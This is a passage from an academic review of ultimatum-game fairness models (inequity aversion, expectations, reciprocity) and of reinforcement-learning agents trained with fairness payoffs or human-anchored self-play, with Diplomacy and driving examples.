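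Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life refused offers no more often than a comparison group. People who described themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did refuse more often, but the extraordinary altruists did not score higher on it than the comparison group.

Buskens and colleagues found the opposite of Yamagishi's result. They classified responders by how they divided money between themselves and another person in a separate task. Prosocial responders refused 46% of low offers, compared with 27% for more individualistic ones. The results may conflict because Buskens and colleagues measured prosociality with simple divisions of money, while Yamagishi used behaviour in games that also involve trust and risk.

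The Fehr–Schmidt formula is compatible with a missing correlation, because α and β are separate parameters, and Blanco and colleagues found them almost unrelated. A person with a high α and a low β would refuse low offers but keep everything in a dictator game. The missing correlation does count against treating a refusal as a sign of general kindness, so an artificial player that refuses low offers is not necessarily fair-minded or cooperative.

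The status explanation also fits the evidence on random offers. Accepting two coins while someone else gets eight may feel like submitting to that person if they chose the split, but not if a lottery did.

### What the responder expected

People's expectations can affect whether they refuse an offer, even when the proposer's options stay the same. Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, had 62 people respond to 180 offers to split €20. Every five rounds, participants saw a chart of the offers that the next group of proposers had supposedly made in an earlier experiment. Each of the four charts combined a high or low average with a wide or narrow spread.

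People refused a given offer more often when the chart had led them to expect high ones. The fitted model implies that if a typical responder has an even chance of accepting an offer when expecting low ones, the same responder would accept it only about 15% of the time when expecting high ones. Acceptance rises so steeply with the amount offered that only about 90 cents more would offset this drop. The charts therefore moved the acceptance threshold by a little over 4% of the sum being split.

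When people expected offers to vary widely, their decisions depended less on the amount offered, and they accepted very low offers more often. This effect was clear only when the expected average was high. A higher expected average moves the rejection curve towards higher offers, while a wider expected spread makes it less steep.

Vavra and colleagues also classified each participant:

- 50% changed their choices with the charts.
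- 39% refused some offers but showed no clear effect of expectations, as inequity aversion would predict.
- 11% accepted everything.

These shares depend on the test. The model with expectations had six more parameters than the simpler one, so a participant had to show a substantial effect to count as using expectations, and the 39% probably includes some people with weak effects. But the test counted effects in either direction, so someone who refused more often after seeing a chart of low offers would also count as using expectations. The actual offers also differed somewhat between conditions because two-thirds of them came from the charts, although the analysis accounted for the size of each offer.

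Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that when responders learned the average offer before deciding, proposers offered more and responders refused more often. Telling responders how much money was being divided had effects similar in size. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike departures from a norm of equity, and that the results do not fit theories in which people dislike having less than those they compare themselves with. Cooper and Dutcher found that people are less willing to accept an offer when the previous one was large, which also fits an account based on expectations.

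*A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz, 2020) goes further and explains refusals as a result of self-interest. A process model describes the steps someone takes to reach a decision, and a resource-rational one assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. In this model, people estimate how good a choice is by imagining only a few of its possible outcomes. Their reference point is the offer they expected, so they experience a smaller offer as a loss. The paper shows that the model can account for the effects of expectations, competition and time pressure.

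A reference point alone does not make refusal attractive. Suppose a responder expects four coins and is offered two. Accepting leaves them two coins short, but refusing leaves them four short. If they judge both outcomes against the same reference point and prefer smaller losses, they accept. Refusing can be the better choice only if they judge it differently, for example as neither a gain nor a loss. That assumption needs its own evidence, because it is used to explain refusals that other models explain by a dislike of unfairness.

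### Putting intentions into the payoff

Rabin (1993) proposed the first widely used model in which people care about intentions. A player in this model wants to be kind to someone who is being kind and unkind to someone who is being unkind. In its simplest form, player *i*'s utility is

$$U_i = \pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1+f_i)$$

- $\pi_i$ is the money that player *i* receives.
- $\tilde f_j$ is how kind player *i* believes player *j* is being. It is negative if *i* thinks *j* is being unkind.
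- $f_i$ is how kind player *i* is being to player *j*.

If $\tilde f_j$ is negative, player *i* raises their utility by hurting player *j*, which makes $f_i$ smaller. Rabin measures kindness by comparing what a player gives with what they could have given. The neutral point is halfway between the largest and smallest payoffs available to the other person, leaving out wasteful choices that help nobody. Rabin divides the difference between the payoff given and this point by the whole range of possible payoffs.

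The same action can have different motives, so to judge whether the proposer is being kind, the responder needs to know what the proposer expected to happen next. An offer of five coins is not generous if the proposer was sure the responder would refuse it. In a psychological game, as economists call it, payoffs depend on players' beliefs as well as their actions. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given their beliefs, and all the beliefs are correct.

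Rabin's model covers games in which players choose simultaneously, so it is a poor fit for the ultimatum game, where the responder sees the offer first. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended it to sequential games by letting players revise their beliefs during the game. They measure an offer's kindness by its distance from the halfway point, without dividing by the range.

In Falk and Fischbacher's sequential model, kindness is the gap between the two players' payoffs multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer had a reasonable way to be kinder. Otherwise it equals ε, which measures how much the responder cares about the outcome alone. ε ranges from 0, for a responder who cares only about intentions, to 1, for one who ignores them.

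The four small games show how much these definitions differ. The table applies each one to the offer of two, assuming that the proposer expected the responder to accept it.

| Proposer's alternative | Observed refusals | Rabin | Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer five | 44% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Offer eight | 27% | −0.5 | −3 | −6ε |
| None | 18% | 0 | 0 | −6ε |
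| Offer zero | 9% | +0.5 | +1 | −6ε |

No column fits all four refusal rates. The first two measures give responders no reason to refuse in the bottom two rows, where some people did. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure also makes the offer twice as unkind when the alternative is eight as when it is five, although people refused it less often in the first case. Falk and Fischbacher's measure correctly predicts the largest contrast and allows for refusals without bad intentions, but it does not distinguish between the last three games.

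For the ordinary game, Falk and Fischbacher's model gives an explicit rejection curve. Let the sum be 1, the offer *c* be less than half, and *p* be the chance of acceptance that, in the responder's view, the proposer expected. The proposer then expected to come out ahead by *p*(1 − 2*c*) on average, and refusing costs the proposer 1 − *c*. The advantage of accepting over refusing is

$$c - \rho\,p\,(1-2c)(1-c)$$

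where ρ measures how strongly the responder cares about reciprocity. In equilibrium the proposer's expectation is correct, so the responder accepts with probability

$$p^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\rho\,(1-2c)(1-c)}\right)$$

If nobody chose the offer, ερ replaces ρ. Falk and Fischbacher illustrate the difference with ρ = 2 and ε = 0.2.

| Offer | Accepted when the proposer chose it | Accepted when chance chose it |
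|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 35% |
| 20% | 21% | 100% |
| 30% | 54% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

A selfish proposer offers this responder about 36%, the smallest offer that is certain to be accepted. The model produces a gradual rejection curve from a single kind of responder, whereas Fehr and Schmidt needed several. But the responder has to choose at random with exactly the right probabilities, and a population of people with different thresholds would produce a similar curve.

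Units matter more in this model than in Fehr and Schmidt's. The reciprocity term multiplies one amount of money by another, so it grows a hundredfold when the sum grows tenfold. If a designer set ρ for a sum of 1 and then used a sum of ten coins, the program would refuse offers far more often. Dividing ρ by ten removes the problem. Without this correction, the model would predict more refusals at higher stakes, whereas people refuse somewhat less often.

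### What a learner would need to know

A program that learns from inequality-averse rewards can calculate each reward from the two players' coins alone. If the rewards reflect reciprocity, the same coins can bring different rewards, depending on what else the proposer could have offered and whether the proposer chose freely. To reproduce the results of Vavra and colleagues, the program would also need an expectation about offers.

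If the program's state contains only the current offer, it cannot learn these differences. Trained on human answers from the four small games in equal numbers, it would refuse an offer of two about a quarter of the time in every game, whereas people refused it more often when the alternative was five and less often when it was zero. Adding the alternatives to the state would fix this without any theory of kindness, but the program would need examples of many different sets of alternatives.

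Beliefs create a harder problem, because in Falk and Fischbacher's model the reward for accepting an offer depends on how likely the proposer thought acceptance was. When a responder with ρ = 2 is offered 20%, accepting is worth about 0.10 more than refusing if the proposer put the chance of acceptance at 10%, but 0.28 less if the proposer put it at 50%. If the proposer learns from experience, accepting becomes less rewarding as the responder does it more often, because the proposer comes to expect it.

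The reward for an action therefore depends on the program's own policy, even when the opponent makes the same offer. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the state and action determine the reward, apart from chance. A designer can fix the belief in advance, for example by assuming that proposers always expect acceptance. The reward then no longer depends on the policy, but this drops the part of the theory that distinguishes an offer the proposer hopes will be accepted from one the proposer expects to be refused.

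Levine (1998) developed a simpler alternative in which people respond to the kind of person they face, not to the intention behind each action. They are kinder to altruistic opponents and harsher to spiteful ones. Fehr and Schmidt note that ordinary game theory is enough for such a model. A program would still have to infer the opponent's type from its behaviour, which is difficult in a one-shot game with only one offer.

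### Inequity aversion as an approximation

The tests above vary features that most ultimatum experiments hold fixed. In the ordinary game, a person can choose any split, so someone who offers less than half has passed up a fairer option. Falk and Fischbacher's intention factor is therefore always 1, and the kindness of an offer depends on the gap between the two players' money, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

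The two models can therefore make identical predictions in the ordinary game. A responder with ρ = 2 who assumes that the proposer expected acceptance refuses offers below about 36%, and so does a responder with α = 1.28, so their answers would not distinguish them however many offers they received.

In that setting, the inequity aversion model is more practical. A designer can estimate α from a person's threshold alone, while a reciprocity model also requires ρ, ε and the person's beliefs. People who refuse an offer that nobody chose, or that the proposer could not avoid, seem to dislike the outcome itself, so inequity aversion is not just reciprocity in another form.

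The approximation fails when α is treated as a fixed personal trait. Refusing an offer of 20% implies an α above one third. By that measure, 44% of responders in the four small games had such an α when the proposer could have offered five instead, but only 9% did when the only alternative was to offer zero. The estimate describes how people respond under particular conditions, so a designer who wants to simulate responses to offers that human proposers choose freely can use it with reasonable confidence, but should measure refusals again if the offers will come from a lottery, a computer or a proposer with few options.

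## Training agents on a payoff that includes fairness

A responder program that earns reward only for its own coins learns to accept almost any offer from a stranger. The most direct way to change this is to change the reward. After each round, the designer calculates the Fehr–Schmidt utility from both players' coins and gives the program that number instead of its winnings, without changing the learning rule.

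Suppose a responder with α = 1 receives offers from a sum of ten coins. Accepting *x* coins, up to five, now gives a payoff of 3*x* − 10, and refusing still gives zero. The table shows the refusal rates the program would converge to with softmax choice and a temperature of one coin.

| Offer | Refusals when coins are the reward | Refusals when Fehr–Schmidt utility is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99.9% |
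| 2 | 12% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 73% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last column falls from near-certain refusal to near-certain acceptance, which no temperature could produce if the payoff counted only coins. The drop is still too steep to match a human population unless the designer mixes several values of α.

### Automata that search for an offer

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave an early demonstration. Their proposer could offer any amount out of 100, including fractions, so it could not keep a table with one entry per offer. They used a continuous action learning automaton, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution over offers with mean μ and spread σ. In each round it tries two offers, the mean and a random draw *x*, and then moves the mean:

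$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \lambda\,\frac{f(x)-f(\mu)}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *f* is the utility an offer brought, and the learning rate λ is 0.05. The mean moves towards the random offer if that offer did better, and away from it if it did worse. Suppose the mean is 40, the spread is 5 and the random offer is 35. A proposer with β = 0.3 gets a utility of 54 from an accepted offer of 40 and 56 from an accepted offer of 35, so the mean falls by 0.02. A similar rule adjusts the spread, which shrinks as the automaton settles.

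The responder followed a fixed rule rather than learning. It refused any offer that would give it negative utility, which for α = 0.6 means any offer below 27.3. De Jong and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, and each run started from an even split and lasted 10,000 rounds.

| Proposer's β | Can the responder refuse? | Offer that theory predicts | Average offer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 | 49.9 |
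| 0.3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27.3 | 27.7 |

The automaton reached the correct solution to the designers' equations each time. De Jong and colleagues also describe it as playing in a human way, but an automaton that settles just above a single fixed threshold matches neither the average human offer nor the human refusal rate.

### Keeping the learner away from the cliff

The reward is hard to learn from because it drops suddenly when the responder refuses. The proposer's utility rises to about 59 as the offer falls towards about 27.3, then drops to zero just below that point. Suppose the spread of offers has shrunk to 0.01, and the mean offer of 27.28 is accepted but a draw of 27.27 is refused. The update then adds 295 to the mean, so the next offer is more than three times the whole sum. De Jong and colleagues saw jumps as large as a million. They fixed this by limiting the difference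 between the two offers' utilities to at most the spread, which reduces the change in this example from 295 to 0.05.

When both offers fail, both utilities are zero and the automaton learns nothing. De Jong and colleagues added a small push towards claiming less, so that the proposer would eventually return to offers the responder accepts. This relies on the designer knowing that the offers failed because the proposer claimed too much.

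The original rule coped with the two-player ultimatum game, but games with more players needed the repairs. In the larger version, players take turns to claim part of the 100 units and the last player gets what is left. If all *n* players have the same α, the worst-off player accepts a share of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha n + n - 1}$$

| Players | Smallest acceptable amount | Average amounts learned |
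|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 41, 41 and 18 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 29, 29, 29 and 13 |
| 10 | 4.0 | About 10.5 for most, 6.7 for the last |

The first of three players could have taken well over half without provoking a refusal, but it claimed less because of the timing of learning. The first two players raise their claims together until the last player is close to refusing, and after that neither can claim more unless the other claims less. De Jong and colleagues instead treat the first player's restraint as another human feature, since few people exploit such a position fully.

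In a follow-up, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) removed the fairness term from the payoff and instead mixed learners with fixed players who always offered 4.5 out of 10 and refused anything less. Each learner used a single number as both its offer and the lowest offer it would accept. Without fixed players, this number fell to about 0.01. In a network of 200 players, 30% of them fixed, the average across all players reached only 2.64, which implies an average of about 1.8 among the learners. When players could drop a neighbour who offered too little and link to someone else, the overall average rose to 4.45.

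In a smaller test, the fixed player offered 4.5 but accepted anything from 1 upwards, and the learners settled on 1. They had adjusted to the lowest offer the fixed player would accept rather than to its own generous offers.

### Separate tables for money and equality

Zhang and colleagues give each program two Q-tables, one for coins and one for equality. The program receives an equality reward *r* whenever both players earn the same amount. It chooses its action from a weighted sum of the two tables:

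$$\hat Q(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{coins}}(s,a) + \omega\,Q_{\text{equality}}(s,a)$$

The weight ω runs from 0, where only coins matter, to 1, where only equality does. (One passage in the paper labels the money-only case as ω = 1, but the equation makes it ω = 0.)

The equality reward raises the share of even offers from about 85% in the money-only case to nearly 100%. Responders' behaviour changes direction twice as the weight grows, as these results for *r* = 0.2 show.

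| Weight on equality | Offers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | More often 0.3 than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | More often 0.5 than 0.3 |
| Close to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often |

When the equality reward has a low weight, a threshold of 0.5 protects the responder, because proposers cut their offers once they see a low threshold. Above a weight of about 0.3, proposers stop cutting their offers because they would lose their own equality reward if the split were unequal. The responder then gets half whether its threshold is 0.3 or 0.5. The two thresholds lead to different results only when the proposer explores by offering 0.3, which happens about once in 300 rounds.

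In such a round, a responder with a threshold of 0.3 accepts and earns 0.3 in coins but no equality reward. A responder with a threshold of 0.5 refuses, so both players get nothing. Zhang and colleagues count this as equal, so the responder collects *r*. Ignoring later rounds, the higher threshold does better when

$$\omega r > 0.3\,(1-\omega)$$

With *r* = 0.2, refusing is worth more than accepting only when the weight exceeds 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, accepting is worth 0.15 and refusing 0.10. At 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing 0.16. This comparison fits the table and the finding that a larger equality reward makes agents switch from accepting to refusing at lower weights.

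Zhang and colleagues describe the low thresholds at middling weights as forgiveness of an occasional bad offer, in line with everyday experience, but they do not compare these thresholds with human data. The low offers the program accepts come from its opponent's random exploration, whereas people who make low offers usually do so deliberately.

The high thresholds return because agents receive the equality reward even when a deal fails. If the reward required a successful deal, refusing an offer of 0.3 would earn nothing in either table, and the responder would have no immediate reason to refuse, even with a heavy weight on equality. Rewarding failed deals also causes the odd result at a weight of 1, where a threshold of 0.8 makes every deal fail and still earns the full reward. Fehr–Schmidt utility also treats two empty-handed players as equal, but it values an even split more highly because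 both players get money. A designer who uses a separate equality reward should therefore keep some weight on coins.

Each of the two tables is updated as if the next action would be the best for that table alone, but the program chooses actions by the weighted sum. The values in the coin table can be based on future low offers while those in the equality table are based on future even splits, so the sum may combine futures that no single policy could produce.

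In a final variant, the proposer is rewarded only for money and remembers only its own last offer, while the responder is still rewarded for equality. The proposer learns to offer even splits once the responder's equality reward and weight are high enough. When both players are rewarded only for money, the proposer ends up making low offers, whereas programs that remembered both players' last choices had usually reached fair splits. Whether players rewarded only for money reach fair splits therefore depends on what the proposer can remember as well as on how heavily it weights future rewards.

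### Beyond the ultimatum game

Most later work on inequality-averse learners concerns cooperation in groups. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built the Fehr–Schmidt penalties into agents that play simple video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the five agents leave the field to clear waste. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Because agents receive rewards at different times, each compares its running total with the others', and older apples gradually count for less in these totals.

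A dislike of being ahead worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. A dislike of being behind worked better in Harvest, where even one such agent could protect the apples by fining those who picked too many, although the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained. Agents that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit, and cooperation survived only if most of the group shared that dislike.

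Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These are not directly comparable with Fehr and Schmidt's averages of 0.85 and 0.315, because the agents' rewards arrive over time. If the running total keeps 95% of its value at each step, the penalties from one apple add up to 20 times the first one, so with β = 0.05 they total as much as a single penalty with β = 1.

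Researchers still use these agents as a baseline, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), but the penalties can backfire. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave half the agents in Harvest three times as much reward per apple as the rest. The low earners were permanently behind, and the penalty for this was so heavy that they stopped moving. Under a related payoff that rewards a target ratio between an agent's own earnings and other agents' earnings, the low earners attacked the high earners instead. Comparing each agent with its own best and worst results, rather than with the others' raw totals, removed much of the problem.

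Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, dropped the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each agent instead estimates how well others are doing from what it would have earned in their place. Cooperation still emerged, but even with a fairness term in the payoff, the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

A different approach uses social preferences only during training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that shared random fractions of one another's rewards. The fractions changed each episode, and the agents had only noisy information about them. Baker tested the agents using only their own payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and defected more often against a program that always defected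 than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without shared rewards ended up defecting against each other.

The agents kept reciprocating after the reason for it had gone, much as people may carry habits from everyday bargaining into the laboratory. But Baker's test games lasted ten rounds, so reciprocating could still increase an agent's reward. A one-shot ultimatum game with strangers would better test whether the habit survives when it lowers the agent's reward.

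### Practising on a simulated person

Training agents against people is slow and expensive, so a designer may use a program that imitates people instead. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained proposers whose only reward was money against the resource-rational model of a responder, which compares each offer with an expected offer.

The proposer chooses among eleven offers, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10%. For each offer, it counts past acceptances and refusals and draws a random acceptance rate consistent with those counts. It multiplies this rate by the money it would keep, then makes the offer with the highest result. This method is called Thompson sampling. If the responder has accepted an offer of 40% eight times out of ten, the drawn rates average 75%, so the proposer expects to earn about 45% of the sum from that offer. An offer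 it has never made could have any acceptance rate, so the proposer sometimes draws a high rate for that offer and tries it.

The proposers settled on offering half. Offers rose to 60% when Nobandegani and colleagues made the simulated responder more sensitive to losses, to represent negative emotions such as anger, and fell to 40% when they made it less sensitive, to represent positive emotions. The direction of these changes agrees with experiments in which people in a bad mood refused more low offers.

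The 60% result also reveals a weakness in the simulator. A proposer keeps 50 units out of 100 from an even split and 40 from an offer of 60%. If it values money in proportion to the amount, it will prefer the larger offer only when the simulated responder refuses at least one even split in five. People almost always accept an even split, and the experiments cited for the effect of bad moods concern low offers. A learner trained to maximise its payoff against the simulator will adapt to the simulator's errors as readily as to its accurate features.

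### Where the refusals come from

In all of these ultimatum experiments, the designer supplied the reason to refuse. De Jong and colleagues wrote it as a fixed rule, Zhang and colleagues paid the responder for equal outcomes, and Nobandegani and colleagues took it from an existing model. The resulting refusals show that the software works, but they provide very little evidence about why people refuse. A payoff would be better supported as an explanation if it also predicted behaviour that the designer had not used to set it. Inequality payoffs fail one such test, since they predict the same refusals whether or not the proposer had a fairer option.

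Designers also have to choose how strong the fairness term should be. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, point out that designers usually set it by hand and judge success by cooperation or total earnings, without comparing the agents' choices with people's. Mehta and Shah instead estimated a guilt weight from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery that could also hurt a partner. The participants chose the safe payment 48.4% of the time. Agents trained with the estimated weight of 1.118 chose it 45.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a weight of 1 and 10.1% for a weight of zero.

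Reporting a human benchmark is an improvement, but the guilt weight has little support. Its standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with a weight of zero and with one ten times as large as the estimate. The units also differ, because the estimate measures changes in happiness on a 100-point scale, while the agents' penalty multiplies a loss of money. With one adjustable weight and only one percentage to match, a close fit could easily be luck.

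A carefully measured fairness weight may still fail in another game. Blanco and colleagues found that people's α and β failed to predict their individual choices in other games. A weight can also fail within the same game when responders differ. De Jong and colleagues gave all agents the same α and β, and expected that giving each agent its own values would produce very similar results. This is doubtful if the proposer keeps meeting new responders. Against Fehr and Schmidt's four kinds of responder, a proposer with β = 0.3 should offer about 44%, because a lower offer is too likely to be refused. Against a single responder with α = 0.6, the same proposer should offer 27%.

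Mixed responders also make learning harder, because acceptance rises in steps at 25%, 33% and 44%, and a proposer just above a step gains by offering slightly less. An automaton that starts at an offer of 30% with a narrow spread would move down to 25% and stay there, although 44% pays better. It would need to explore more widely or start from several points to find the best offer.

Using one number for both roles, as in the 2014 follow-up, removes another kind of human variety, because people's offers and thresholds often differ.

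### When the aim is to get on with people

De Jong and colleagues wanted programs that bargain with people, or on their behalf, to act in line with human expectations. A designer can therefore reply that explaining human refusals was not the aim. A program can meet those expectations without refusing for human reasons, just as a translation program can be useful without understanding a sentence as a person does.

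Building in a threshold can also help a program earn more money. A program that bargains with thousands of strangers soon becomes known for what it accepts, so refusing low offers can lead others to offer it more, as in the model of Nowak and colleagues.

This aim calls for a different test, one that measures how often people and the program reach a deal, what each side earns, and whether people would choose to bargain with the program again. The agents built by de Jong, Zhang, Nobandegani and their colleagues faced only other programs, so none has been tested this way.

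The 2008 proposer would probably do badly. Among Fehr and Schmidt's responders, 60% would accept its offer of 27.7, so it would earn about 43 of the 100 units on average. Offering a third would earn it 60. The best offer could be lower if people accept low offers more readily from a machine, as they did in the experiment by Sanfey and colleagues.

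## Learning from records of human play

A designer can make a program bargain like a person without deciding why people refuse low offers. The designer trains the program on records of human play to predict people's choices, then lets it improve its play while staying close to those predictions.

The first step is called imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. For a responder in the one-shot ultimatum game, it requires little more than counting. If people refused 50 of 100 recorded offers of two coins, the program refuses two coins half the time. Most research on the second step uses larger games, where self-play was the obvious alternative but turned out to have a serious weakness.

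### Why self-play can miss human conventions

Self-play works well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, a program that finds an equilibrium strategy by playing against itself will not lose on average to any opponent, including people.

The ultimatum game has no such guarantee, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing and every split can be a Nash equilibrium. One population trained by self-play might settle on offers and acceptance thresholds of three coins, and another on five. Each population does well when its members play each other, but a proposer from the first earns nothing when paired with a responder from the second.

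The board game Diplomacy has the same problem on a much larger scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies have to agree on who attacks and who supports. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to rely on shared habits.

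Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

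| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot is an older agent that plans one turn ahead with models of human play. A lone DORA did slightly worse than average among six SearchBots, but six DORAs beat a lone SearchBot by a wide margin, so DORA is not simply a weak player. The middle rows are the best evidence for incompatible equilibria, because the two DORAs were trained by the same method with different random seeds, and each did badly among copies of the other.

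Starting self-play from human games helped the agent a great deal against human-like opponents, but it still drifted away from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the agent predicted only 37.8% of human players' orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

### A penalty for leaving the anchor

Jacob and colleagues keep the human model in use while the agent plans. They call it the anchor policy, and penalise the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

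$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

- $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$.
- $Q(a)$ is the reward it expects from that action.
- $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the anchor policy gives to the same action.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the agent chooses exactly as the anchor does, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The best policy under this objective is

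$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and increases them for actions with higher rewards. In Diplomacy, the reward from an action depends on the other players' orders, so the agent has to adjust all seven players' policies repeatedly until they stop changing. An ultimatum responder that has already seen the offer needs only one calculation, because its reward then depends only on its own choice.

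Suppose the offer is two coins out of ten and people refuse it half the time. Copying people exactly earns one coin on average and no penalty, for a total of 1. Always accepting earns two coins but has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, for a total of 2 − 0.69λ. With λ = 0.5 always accepting is better, at 1.65, while with λ = 10 it is far worse, at −4.9. The best policy lies between the two and refuses with probability

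$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,e^{2/\lambda}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{2/\lambda}}$$

This is 1.8% with λ = 0.5 and 45% with λ = 10. The table adds two other offers, using invented but plausible human refusal rates.

| Offer | People refuse | Agent with λ = 0.5 refuses | Agent with λ = 10 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 1% | almost never | 0.6% |

For the offer of two coins, the formula is the same as softmax choice with a temperature of λ, because the anchor gives accepting and refusing equal probability. The two differ at other offers. A softmax responder with a temperature of ten coins refuses 38% of even splits, whereas the anchored agent refuses 0.6%, because people hardly ever refuse them.

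However, a monetary reward can only make the agent refuse positive offers less often, so no finite λ makes it imitate a responder better than the anchor it started from. A designer who only wants imitation should use the anchor unchanged or give the agent a payoff that includes fairness.

Using the reward does improve imitation in games where people are trying to win. Jacob and colleagues added a search that looks several moves ahead to a model of strong amateur chess players, and its accuracy at predicting their moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Models that only imitate strong players tend to play worse than the people they copy, probably because they reproduce the moves without the planning behind them, and adding planning corrects some of these mistakes. Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game also costs the player money, but people do it on purpose,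 so a model that treats refusals as mistakes to correct imitates them less accurately.

The penalty weight also depends on the units. If the sum grows from ten coins to 100 and λ stays at 10, the agent's refusal rate for a 20% offer falls from 45% to 12%, assuming people still refuse such an offer half the time. Multiplying λ by ten as well keeps the rate at 45%.

### The 2022 tournament

In Diplomacy, where all the players' scores add up to 1, Jacob and colleagues found that an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. They tested its strength only against other programs. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues entered a successor, Diplodocus, in a tournament with people in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

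Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using a range of λ values. Higher values keep play closer to the human anchor, and lower values allow freer pursuit of reward. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so its play can be less human-like than the play it predicts from others.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one.

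| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

DORA ranked low in games with real people, which confirms what the tests against human-like programs had suggested. The order of the top three is much less certain, because each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

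### Later agents

Diplomacy researchers have since moved to language models. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined a language model with strategic planning so that it could negotiate in words. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero's play as human-level and cites a 2024 analysis that credits its success mainly to strategy rather than communication. In *DipLLM* (2025), Xu, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for the no-press game, using the anchored choice rule as the target. Their model outperformed Cicero with about 1.5% as much training data, a figure they estimated from computing use. Beating another program with less data shows strength and efficiency, but it does not show that an agent plays like a person.

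The clearest recent test of how much human data an anchor needs comes from driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They added a penalty for departing from a model of human driving, and varied the amount of human driving data used to train that model. They then placed each simulated driver among road users that followed recorded human paths.

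| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% |

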